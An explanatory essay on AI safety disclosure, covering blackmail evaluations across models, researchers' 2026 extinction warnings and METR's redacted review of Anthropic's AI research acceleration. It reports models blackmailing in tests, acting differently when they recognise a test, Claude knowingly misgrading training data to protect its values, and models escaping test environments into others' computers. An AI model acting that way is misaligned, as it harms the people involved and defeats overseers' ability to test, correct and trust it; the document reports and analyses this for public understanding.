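| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12%, in an adapted test |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9%, in an adapted test |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1%, in an adapted test |

The researchers adapted the test for o3 and o4-mini because these models had misunderstood the original instructions and invented details. The last three rates aren't strictly comparable with the others, but they are low enough to undermine the claim that every model behaves alike.

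Many reports made that claim anyway. Harvey (2025), in *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be*, wrote that every major model tested had done the same thing, and Longreads described rivals' results as exactly the same as Claude's. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, wrongly gave DeepSeek-R1's 79% as the lowest rate.

Anthropic's defenders had also exaggerated. In May thezvi had written that o3 would "totally do this with far less provocation", and Aengus Lynch, an outside researcher who worked on the June study, had posted that the team saw blackmail across all frontier models. A rate of 9% is consistent with Lynch's post, but few of his readers would have guessed that one leading company's models differed so much.

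Anthropic had an interest in showing that its competitors shared its problem. But its own model tied for the worst result, and it released its methods so that competitors could test their own models. The researchers also stressed that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and had not seen this behaviour in real use.

In the same study, direct orders not to endanger people or use private affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. When the researchers asked Claude to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it thought it was in a test. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the blackmail were only play-acting for the testers, as critics had claimed.

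### Why the developer that reports a fault gets the blame

One customer who gave up on Claude accepted in the online discussion that OpenAI or any other AI company might be doing the same, but wrote, "I only KNOW about Anthropic, hence my decision to avoid them."

Suppose two developers' models would both misbehave in 80 out of 100 runs of the same test, but only one developer runs the test and publishes the result. A customer who sees that figure may switch to the other developer, which would then gain a customer by not looking for the problem, even though she would be no safer there. In the unravelling model, customers treat silence as bad news, but here they gave the silent companies the benefit of the doubt.

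David Manheim, a policy researcher, compared Anthropic to the only car company that publicly tracks how many people its cars kill. Such a company would look monstrously unsafe, but it would also have the clearest incentive to reduce the number. By this comparison, disclosure benefits the public but may reduce the company's sales.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who rarely defends AI companies, argued in posts that thezvi reproduced that people should criticise OpenAI for not finding or not reporting the same thing. That would teach OpenAI to look harder "instead of training Anthropic to shut up". He thought it fair to blame Anthropic for building a more powerful model at all. He also wanted independent, government-appointed observers to run such tests at every company and publish the results whether or not the company agreed. People could then criticise a bad result without discouraging anyone from reporting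 the next one.

This argument shouldn't protect a company from every criticism. If a developer reports a dangerous fault and releases the model anyway, people can object to the release. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade asked people at the time not to punish Bowman for reporting the behaviour, but thought they could reasonably argue that Anthropic shouldn't have released a model that might still behave that way.

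### Two lessons about openness

Many observers expected developers to publish less. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote that the reaction punished Anthropic for releasing full safety tests and that more companies would now hide their results. Goldman shared this worry and pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. In March, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its card, which one governance expert called "meager".

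The anger at Anthropic can't have caused those omissions, because they came first. Companies already had reasons to publish little. A company that publishes no card gets a few complaints from specialists, but a million people may read the worst sentence in a 120-page card. An executive who compared those outcomes that week would probably have concluded that publishing less was safer.

Openness also let people correct mistakes quickly. Browne could test Allred's theory because Anthropic had described the instructions and tools that produced the behaviour. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind praised Anthropic for reporting so much strange behaviour and said this was very helpful to researchers at other companies who wanted to make their own models safer. Somebody replied to him, "Then why don’t you do it?" A writer for the technical publisher O'Reilly also commended Anthropic and assumed that most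 of its competitors would have preferred to keep quiet.

People also argued about what an AI system should do when it discovers a crime, a more important question than whether Bowman should keep his job. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that human employees can refuse to fake data and sometimes report it, and asked why activists would want to replace them with AI systems that would never do either. Ladish thought an AI should never report its users to the authorities on its own initiative, because governments could use such systems to control people. The public could have this argument before such systems were common because Anthropic had disclosed the behaviour early.

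Both lessons seem right, but they apply to different people. Researchers and rival developers gained most from the disclosure, while Anthropic and Bowman received most of the abuse. Correcting the record also took longer than distorting it. Browne's first replications came within days, but the comparison across 16 models took another month. By then, some of the people who had vowed to stop using Claude had presumably stopped following the story.

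### Whether Anthropic became less candid

Anthropic continued to publish unflattering results. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the autumn of 2025, it disclosed that the model often appeared to realise it was being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened in about 13% of the conversations in one automated assessment. Anthropic still judged the model safe, but it called the finding an "urgent sign" that its tests needed to be more realistic. The disclosure gave critics a reason to doubt the model's other safety results, including the favourable ones.

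Bowman didn't lose his job. In 2026 he and other researchers published the follow-up to the June 2025 study. Lynch and colleagues tested models from six developers and reported failures by Anthropic's models as well as its rivals'. In one simulation, set inside Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 coached an employee to reveal confidential information about a misleading safety claim, which was close to the subject that had caused Bowman so much trouble. In another test, Claude Opus 4.8 knowingly gave wrong grades to conversations meant for use in training, to protect behaviour that it considered morally right.

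They also showed that the substantial progress Anthropic had reported in reducing blackmail depended partly on the model noticing the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate in the original tests had fallen to 0%, but it rose to about 7%, still far below 96%, when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. Few outsiders could have discovered this, because they can't examine or alter what happens inside Anthropic's models.

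The researchers had changed how they presented their results more than how willing they were to report them. In their opening summary, they state that the failures come from experiments and "are not real-world incidents", so someone who quotes a sentence or two is more likely to include the conditions as well. They also published all the transcripts of their experiments. Readers can use these to check whether a startling quotation is typical, but not to find out what Anthropic tested and chose not to publish.

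## The extinction warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, several AI researchers said outright that AI might kill everyone. Their warnings went well beyond what more than a thousand of their colleagues had been willing to sign six weeks earlier. They also drew a far larger audience than Sam Bowman had when he accidentally frightened people with one badly worded sentence about a test.

### The July letter

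Employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July. They argued that AI companies might soon automate their own research, that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for setting the pace of AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

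*STATEMENT* (2026), from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, puts the number of signers at more than 1,300 by 4 August. An early count in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* compared the signatures with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. By that count, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The LinkedIn totals presumably include salespeople and accountants, so the shares among researchers were probably higher.

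The signers didn't all want the same thing. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and thought it might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had criticised the 2024 letter on the right to warn, signed this one but hoped the new tools wouldn't become excessive. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, so their employees could sign it without contradicting their employers.

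The letter didn't mention extinction. thezvi thought this was a deliberate and sensible way to attract more signatures. Nate Soares of MIRI objected that "emerging risks" was ambiguous. He suspected that readers would take it to mean the hacking already in the news, while many signers meant machines that might replace humanity. If he was right, the public learned from the letter that many employees wanted the option of slowing down, but learned much less about why.

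### What the researchers said

Jacob Coxon, 27, had worked on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. He spent nearly three years at OpenAI and then four months at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced his resignation on X. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade, and that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he thought OpenAI's staff hadn't taken in how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they didn't trust any rival to be as careful.

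Two days later, the post had more than 150 million views, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). One person can view a post several times, so fewer people than that saw it, but the audience was still very large for someone who had never spoken publicly about AI before.

Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* pointed out that Coxon acknowledged he wasn't revealing any secrets. Fortune (2026) counted his post as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at frontier developers since 2023. Coxon attributed the post's reach mostly to timing. Over the summer, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing had broken out of their test environments and got into other organisations' computers without permission. People were already angry about data centres and worried about their jobs.

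The reaction of Coxon's former colleagues probably mattered as much. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, stressed that he was speaking for himself and wrote that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

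Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment work and later headed safety at a US government AI centre, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation on 9 September. He warned that if a superintelligence were built without more robust alignment, people would permanently lose control of it, and most could then die.

Two researchers who had recently left Google DeepMind also issued warnings within a week of Coxon's post. Bilal Chughtai wrote that AI had the potential to kill everyone. DeepMind had once barred public discussion of extinction, according to one former employee. Josh Engels had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI to join METR, which tests AI models. He pointed to AI systems that had colluded, hidden their actions and manipulated people, according to IT之家's *谷歌研究员离职警告：AI风险太高，我们可能没时间了* (2026), a Chinese report on his departure. He worried less about the damage from any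 one incident than about such systems becoming more unreliable as they gained independence.

News reports often ran these warnings together, but they made different claims:

| Speaker | Position at the time | Claim | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Leaving Anthropic | AI's builders believe it could kill everyone | By the end of the decade |
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | More than a 10% chance that AI kills all humans | Within the next decade |
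| Samuel Marks | Anthropic | Developers believe AI could cause extinction or something similarly bad | Possibly the next few years |
| Paul Christiano | Joining the OpenAI foundation's board | Most people could die if a poorly aligned superintelligence escapes control | Loss of control possible very soon |
| Josh Engels | METR, formerly DeepMind | A frighteningly high chance of immense harm | Within five years |
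| Bilal Chughtai | Formerly DeepMind | AI has the potential to kill everyone | No date, but time may be short |

Only Hubinger gave a number, 10% over the decade to 2036. Coxon's decade ends around 2030. If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over the ten years, about 4% would fall before the end of 2030, so applying the full 10% to Coxon's date would more than double his estimate for that period. The risk probably isn't spread evenly, since it depends on systems that nobody has built yet.

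### A guess that sounded like an alarm

Axios explained that in an AI laboratory, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Other people compared the figure with risks they knew. Few people, for example, would board a plane if the manufacturer's head of safety said it had a 10% chance of crashing.

A manufacturer can base its figure on counts of flights and crashes, but Hubinger's reflects only the strength of his belief, because there are no past superintelligences to count.

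However, uncertainty isn't a reason to relax. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that alignment will be fairly easy, with a 1% chance of extinction, or hard, with a 19% chance. Her overall estimate is then 10%. If she has to decide today whether to build the system, she faces the same danger as if she knew the chance was exactly 10%.

Suppose a year of research would tell her which case she is in. She could then build the system if alignment is easy, at a 1% risk, and stop if it is hard. Since the two cases are equally likely, the overall chance of extinction would fall from 10% to 0.5%. The less we know about a danger, the more we may gain by waiting to find out. A researcher who says "10%, but really I have no idea" has given a good argument for slowing down, provided that we would learn something from the delay.

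People who took Hubinger's number as a safety warning understood its main practical meaning. Soares had made a similar point about the July letter, arguing that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed over whether it had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation. The public wasn't foolish to find such numbers shocking, though Hubinger may have been used to discussing them with colleagues.

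Some people read more into the post than Hubinger wrote. The writer Cal Newport treated it as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger was describing something he feared, and he didn't say that Anthropic's AI in particular would do the killing. But he works for a company that is trying to build more powerful AI, so his position differs from that of an astronomer warning about an asteroid. Newport exaggerated in his headline, but he identified why so many people were angry.

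Readers could also easily miss that the warnings were mainly about future systems. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Coxon distinguished these systems from today's AI in an interview with WIRED, and Hubinger's post referred to superintelligence. Someone who read only "AI could kill all humans" might have thought the warning applied to the chatbots they already used.

Some comparisons with other people's estimates also obscured differences in what was being estimated. In 2025, Dario Amodei told Axios there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes that leave people alive. A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers found a typical estimate of 5% for extinction or similarly severe outcomes, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Nolan called the second figure close to Hubinger's, but Hubinger's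 estimate was considerably more pessimistic because it was for everyone dying within ten years.

The most important omission from the alarming quotations was probably the disagreement among experts. Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Sam Altman in 2023, saw cyberattacks and disinformation as serious risks but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considered complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. But he praised Hubinger for being precise, since people often use "existential risk" to mean very different things.

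Hubinger supplied most of the context himself. He said that the number was his own, and he specified the period it covered and the problem that remained unsolved. Unlike many readers of Bowman's post, Hubinger's readers understood roughly what he meant, but they couldn't tell from his post whether he was right.

### The charge of marketing

Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public. It hoped to start selling them as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing its own sale. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) noted that sceptics have long suspected AI companies of talking about the end of humanity to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon anticipated this suspicion by writing that his post was "not a marketing stunt".

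He had unusually good evidence for this. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before their equity vests, and he left two months before his would have. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but accusing the company of gambling with people's lives would be unlikely to make that equity more valuable.

Coxon sought attention and got it. He gave The Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, then did a round of interviews. Gizmodo observed that he would now have more career choices than the week before. Lambert suspected that Coxon had also asked safety campaigners to spread the post, but thought that he was sincere and that nobody had expected such a huge response. Planning for publicity is weak evidence about sincerity, because a person who thinks everyone might die has good reason to want a large audience.

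A better criticism is that Coxon gave outsiders almost nothing to check. Forlini complained that he named no project to stop and offered no emails or other proof that managers had ignored a danger. The journalist Taylor Lorenz said this would increase fear and lead to "terrible policy". Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but worried about what the pressure to race would make it do later. His statement that "neither company is acting responsibly" was therefore a judgement about the race, although many readers probably took it as an accusation of specific wrongdoing.

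Publishing internal documents might have answered the critics, but it could have broken Coxon's duty of confidentiality and exposed information that helps attackers. He could at least have said more about what he wanted the companies to do differently. Forlini thought his vagueness had one advantage, because other researchers might find it easier to speak up if they didn't have to bring proof.

The evidence that Hubinger and Marks were sincere was less obvious, because they still worked for Anthropic and presumably stood to gain if its shares did well. But the statement "we do not yet have a plan" would be strange in an advertisement, because it showed investors that the company hadn't solved the problem that might matter most and gave regulators a reason to interfere. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, soon wrote that the share sale must be paused until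 somebody investigated the claims. His response shows that the posts carried a serious commercial risk, which a competent marketing department would have foreseen, but it doesn't prove that they weren't marketing, since publicity can backfire.

AI developers also expressed this fear before they had products to sell. Shane Legg of DeepMind gave his estimate of 5% or 50% in 2011, and Altman published his essay about extinction before OpenAI existed. Some executives with a great deal to sell have instead made reassuring statements. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Altman said later that year that he didn't think we would all go extinct. If frightening people were clearly the best way to sell AI, we would expect more executives to do it.

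These earlier statements are good evidence that the belief is real, but they don't explain why a company repeats it when it does. In January, Fortune (2026) judged that a long warning by Amodei was sincere and also suited Anthropic's brand, since he repeatedly recommended the kind of written "constitution" that sets Anthropic's models apart from its competitors'. The blogger Alberto argued that AI companies try to keep worried employees partly because being seen to care about not killing everyone is good for business. If so, a researcher's honest concern can also help sell the product.

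### Evidence of sincerity

Honest people and salesmen can use the same words, so we learn more from what they do. A warning is more convincing if the speaker knowingly accepts a personal loss to give it, as Coxon did, or if it includes facts that make the speaker's own work look bad. Private messages from before the share sale would also help. The charge of marketing would be much stronger if Anthropic's managers had discussed how many investors a frightening post would attract, and very weak if they had begged Hubinger not to post.

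Lobbying is probably the best test of whether a company believes its own warnings. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained that technology companies have often said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example, which Axios reported, was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. A company that expected catastrophe might still oppose a badly written bill, but if it opposed every binding rule that would cost it money, we should discount its warnings heavily. Lobbying is weak evidence of what an individual researcher believes, because researchers don't choose the lobbyists.

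Another test is whether the company repeats its warnings where a false statement could get it into legal trouble, such as in its S-1, the document that describes its risks to investors. A later test is whether its leaders keep talking about extinction after the shares are sold.

None of this would settle whether the researchers are right. Lambert thought that many staff at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, were sincere but out of touch, because they lived among people who shared their beliefs with almost religious energy. Marks's observation that senior employees worry more is open to the same doubt. They may worry because they have seen more, or companies founded by worried people may promote those who agree with them.

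The dispute is largely about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building its successors. The researchers fear, roughly, that because AI already speeds up AI research and exceeds people in areas such as mathematics, it will spread to the rest of the work and make progress too fast for anyone to monitor. Lambert accepts that AI helps, but he expects people's decisions, limited computing power and AI's weaknesses in intuition and creativity to keep slowing progress. One of his readers replied that models had already escaped human control without any self-improvement. That is a good reason not to be complacent about current systems, but it doesn't show that the next ones could kill everybody.

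### Whether distant dangers distract from present ones

Some critics think talk of extinction harms the public even if it is sincere. In April 2026, five months before Coxon's post, *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compared AI companies with the tobacco industry. Cigarette makers answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argued that when AI executives draw attention to enormous future dangers, they make discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms seem small, and suggest that only their companies can control what they have made.

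His main evidence is a sequence of events in Europe. A 2021 European Commission document didn't list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the one-sentence warning that AI executives had signed that May, then praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. He also points out that executives who called for a moratorium on new models in March 2023 didn't observe one themselves.

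The broken moratorium is embarrassing, but each company could say that it would stop only if the others did. The European sequence is suggestive, but companies had ordinary commercial reasons to lobby against the Act and might have won the same concessions without anyone mentioning extinction. Many people who signed the 2023 warning were academics with no AI model to sell. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the executives had a secret plan. He thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it.

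By September 2026 it was also harder to separate distant dangers from present ones. On 3 September, before Coxon's post, the sponsors of three state AI laws issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). It cited AI agents that had cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. People who fear extinction and people who only want secure computers could both support outside audits and prompt reporting of such incidents. If the same law deals with both dangers, attention to one needn't reduce attention to the other.

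The argument is stronger where the remedies compete, since a senator who spends a year on a treaty about superintelligence has less time for deepfakes. Lambert feared a different kind of distraction, in which people who reject talk of extinction start to dismiss every concern about AI safety. He saw little room left for someone who worries about cyberattacks and engineered diseases but not about extinction.

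### What followed the posts

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered the Associated Press. An Anthropic spokesperson then told CNBC that the company had always been open about AI's enormous benefits and unprecedented risks, and that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. In that reply, the spokesperson neither disputed nor endorsed Hubinger's number.

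Amodei went much further on 12 September, when he published a 3,800-word essay urging the industry to slow the development of its most advanced systems, which Altman and Elon Musk supported, according to 凤凰网's *又一位研究员发布离职警告 谷歌前员工：AI可能害死所有人* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's. The essay proposed giving independent evaluators access to frontier systems and coordinating with governments. Within four days, Amodei was publicly asking for something close to what Coxon, who had left his company, wanted.

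Officials were divided. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" and that the free market, industry cooperation and work with government could reduce the harm. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Representative Lori Trahan used the resignations to promote a bill to oversee advanced models. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He also arranged a briefing for other senators.

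Coxon's post clearly prompted the statements by Hubinger and Marks, who were replying to him, and by Michael and Sacks, who were reacting to the controversy. It probably had less influence on the other developments. Sanders had already called for AI safeguards, and his staff are unlikely to have devised a ban overnight. Michael also said that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, but that move resulted from an earlier dispute over military use. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day of Coxon's post that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, but that argument was already established in Washington.

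The other researchers' departures are also poor evidence of Coxon's influence. Engels left DeepMind before Coxon resigned, about three weeks before announcing his own departure. Coxon's example can't have made him leave, though it may have encouraged him to explain himself in public. Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI foundation's board had presumably been under discussion for more than a day.

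The posts' influence is hardest to judge in the case of Amodei's essay. He had signed the July letter, and Altman had talked about the need to slow down that month, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Two days before Coxon's post, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at maximum speed for much longer. Amodei may well have been drafting his essay already. The posts probably had less effect on what he believed than on when he published the essay and how many people read it.

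The effect on public opinion is even harder to isolate. Views show that a post reached people but not whether it persuaded them. To measure a change in opinion, a pollster would need to have asked the same question shortly before 8 September and again afterwards. Even then, a rise in fear could have had several causes, because OpenAI released a much more powerful model on 3 September and the summer's hacking was still in the news. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported that AI was already a central issue in the November midterm elections because of electricity bills and jobs.

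The people who spoke did face some consequences. Lambert described factions within AI attacking Coxon personally and picking over details of his account. Anthropic's first public reply did not criticize Hubinger or Marks, which is mildly reassuring, but a company could punish them slowly and quietly if it wanted to, for instance by refusing permission for interviews. The most serious penalty proposed in public was Sacks's demand to halt the share sale, which would have hurt their employer and every colleague who owned its stock. Consequences like that make managers nervous about candid staff.

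Speaking openly hadn't become normal by November. The two DeepMind employees who discussed their contracts with the press stayed anonymous, as did the sources who described fears about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Coxon had urged his fellow researchers to "call for different conditions", and some were evidently willing to do so anonymously.

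## What Anthropic told reviewers and investors in 2026

Jacob Coxon couldn't easily back up his warning without breaching confidentiality. A company can avoid this problem by showing its evidence to outside reviewers in confidence and letting them publish their conclusions. Anthropic tried this in 2026 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, so it had to describe its dangers to investors under laws that punish misleading statements.

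METR and the investors both had reason to ask how much AI is speeding up AI research. If each model helps build the next, people may have less and less time to test a model before its successor arrives.

### The February and August risk reports

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed but found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR thought the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that AI could dangerously speed up research long before automating all of it. METR accepted the conclusion largely because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

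So METR was willing to criticise the company that gave it access. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the reviewers hadn't considered whether Anthropic was right to keep the survey and other internal evidence out of the public report.

In the public version of the next report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Twice as fast is a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. METR also read a private version, which Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and thought this more likely to be too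 high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a speedup factor of 1.97. That falls short of doubling by about eleven days of progress a year at the old rate, and nobody can measure AI progress nearly that precisely. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

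METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

Anthropic's public sentence was therefore defensible, but it left out the company's doubt. Trade secrets and the risk of misuse can't explain this omission, because the words "it seems plausible" wouldn't help a rival or an attacker build anything. Anthropic may simply have wanted a clear sentence, but the omission made the threshold look further away than the company privately thought it might be.

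### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's main assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic could still refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor got the chance to try the unreleased models.

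METR could describe only one measurement in detail. It used Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025, including models the company had never released. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

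The estimated speedup depends heavily on the earlier period. Suppose scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, which is 1.9 times as fast. If the earlier years were unusually slow for Anthropic, and 12 points would have been normal, the current pace is only about 1.6 times the normal one. METR acknowledged that a slow start might have inflated its estimate, which fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

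Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The limit to well-specified tasks matters because a model may improve quickly at problems with a checkable answer and slowly at deciding which problem to work on. AP (2026) left it out when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

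METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused progress to accelerate. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic's staff, answering informal polls, said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. It seems odd that the company's models should then improve only twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, showed how both could be roughly right. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. Her reasoning goes like this:

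1. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power. If only the methods arrive faster, they have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of the work, so researchers have to be four to nine times as productive.
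3. Easy discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up. To keep up the new pace for several months, researchers need a still larger boost, maybe about tenfold.

METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's assumptions are rough too. But anyone can redo her calculation with different numbers, which readers can't do with most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

### Who decides what to redact

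Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material included estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, details of the bottlenecks that might slow research, and forecasts for future models. Cotra pointed out that METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit were also missing.

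Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The reason is plausible and partly about safety, since helping rivals go faster makes the race worse. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because outsiders can't judge whether the reason is good without seeing the redacted material.

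Embarrassment doesn't explain most of the redactions well, because Anthropic let METR publish that the company's research was accelerating sharply and that its August report had understated this. I find it harder to explain why Anthropic, midway through the work, dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. A low figure for safety would have embarrassed a company known for caution. Rivals might have liked to know the figure, but Anthropic could have shown it to METR in confidence, as it did with much else.

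Readers can test Anthropic's public models, but for the unreleased ones they have only the scores METR published, which outsiders can't confirm because they can't run the models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that someone who looked only at public models could have seen a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that the internal scores rule this out (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

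For the rest, readers have to decide how far to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models for the work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also admitted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. These disclosures are somewhat reassuring, but they can't replace the evidence.

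METR had managed a more open review that spring. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. Except where the report noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to the conclusions. The subject probably made this easier, since describing how an agent might misbehave reveals less about how to train a better one.

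Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee on business and science, also requested the full, unredacted report, and Anthropic refused on commercial grounds. Byrne (2026) asked again on 4 December, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, this time for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but saw none for withholding it from a committee whose job is to scrutinise AI.

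He is right that an argument against publication is not in itself an argument against a confidential briefing. But Anthropic has some reason to worry about Parliament, because in 2018 another committee published internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed. The current committee might accept an offer to let members read the report in a supervised room without taking copies.

Anthropic could also set a date for lifting the redactions, since a training method worth protecting in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year later. In the meantime, Anthropic could publish a hash of the full report, as it did for the software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found, so that nobody could alter the report without detection before its release.

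### The law on selling shares

A company must file an S-1 before it first sells shares to the American public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. Anthropic warns on the cover that the information is incomplete and may change, and that no regulator has vouched for its accuracy. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews such filings and can ask for changes, but the company is responsible for what it tells investors.

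Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the final version contains an untrue statement of an important fact, or leaves out a fact that readers need in order not to be misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, unless they can show that they investigated properly. A fact is important if a reasonable investor would care about it, so the company can't leave it out just because it is embarrassing. But the company might not have to disclose a danger to the public that doesn't threaten the shares.

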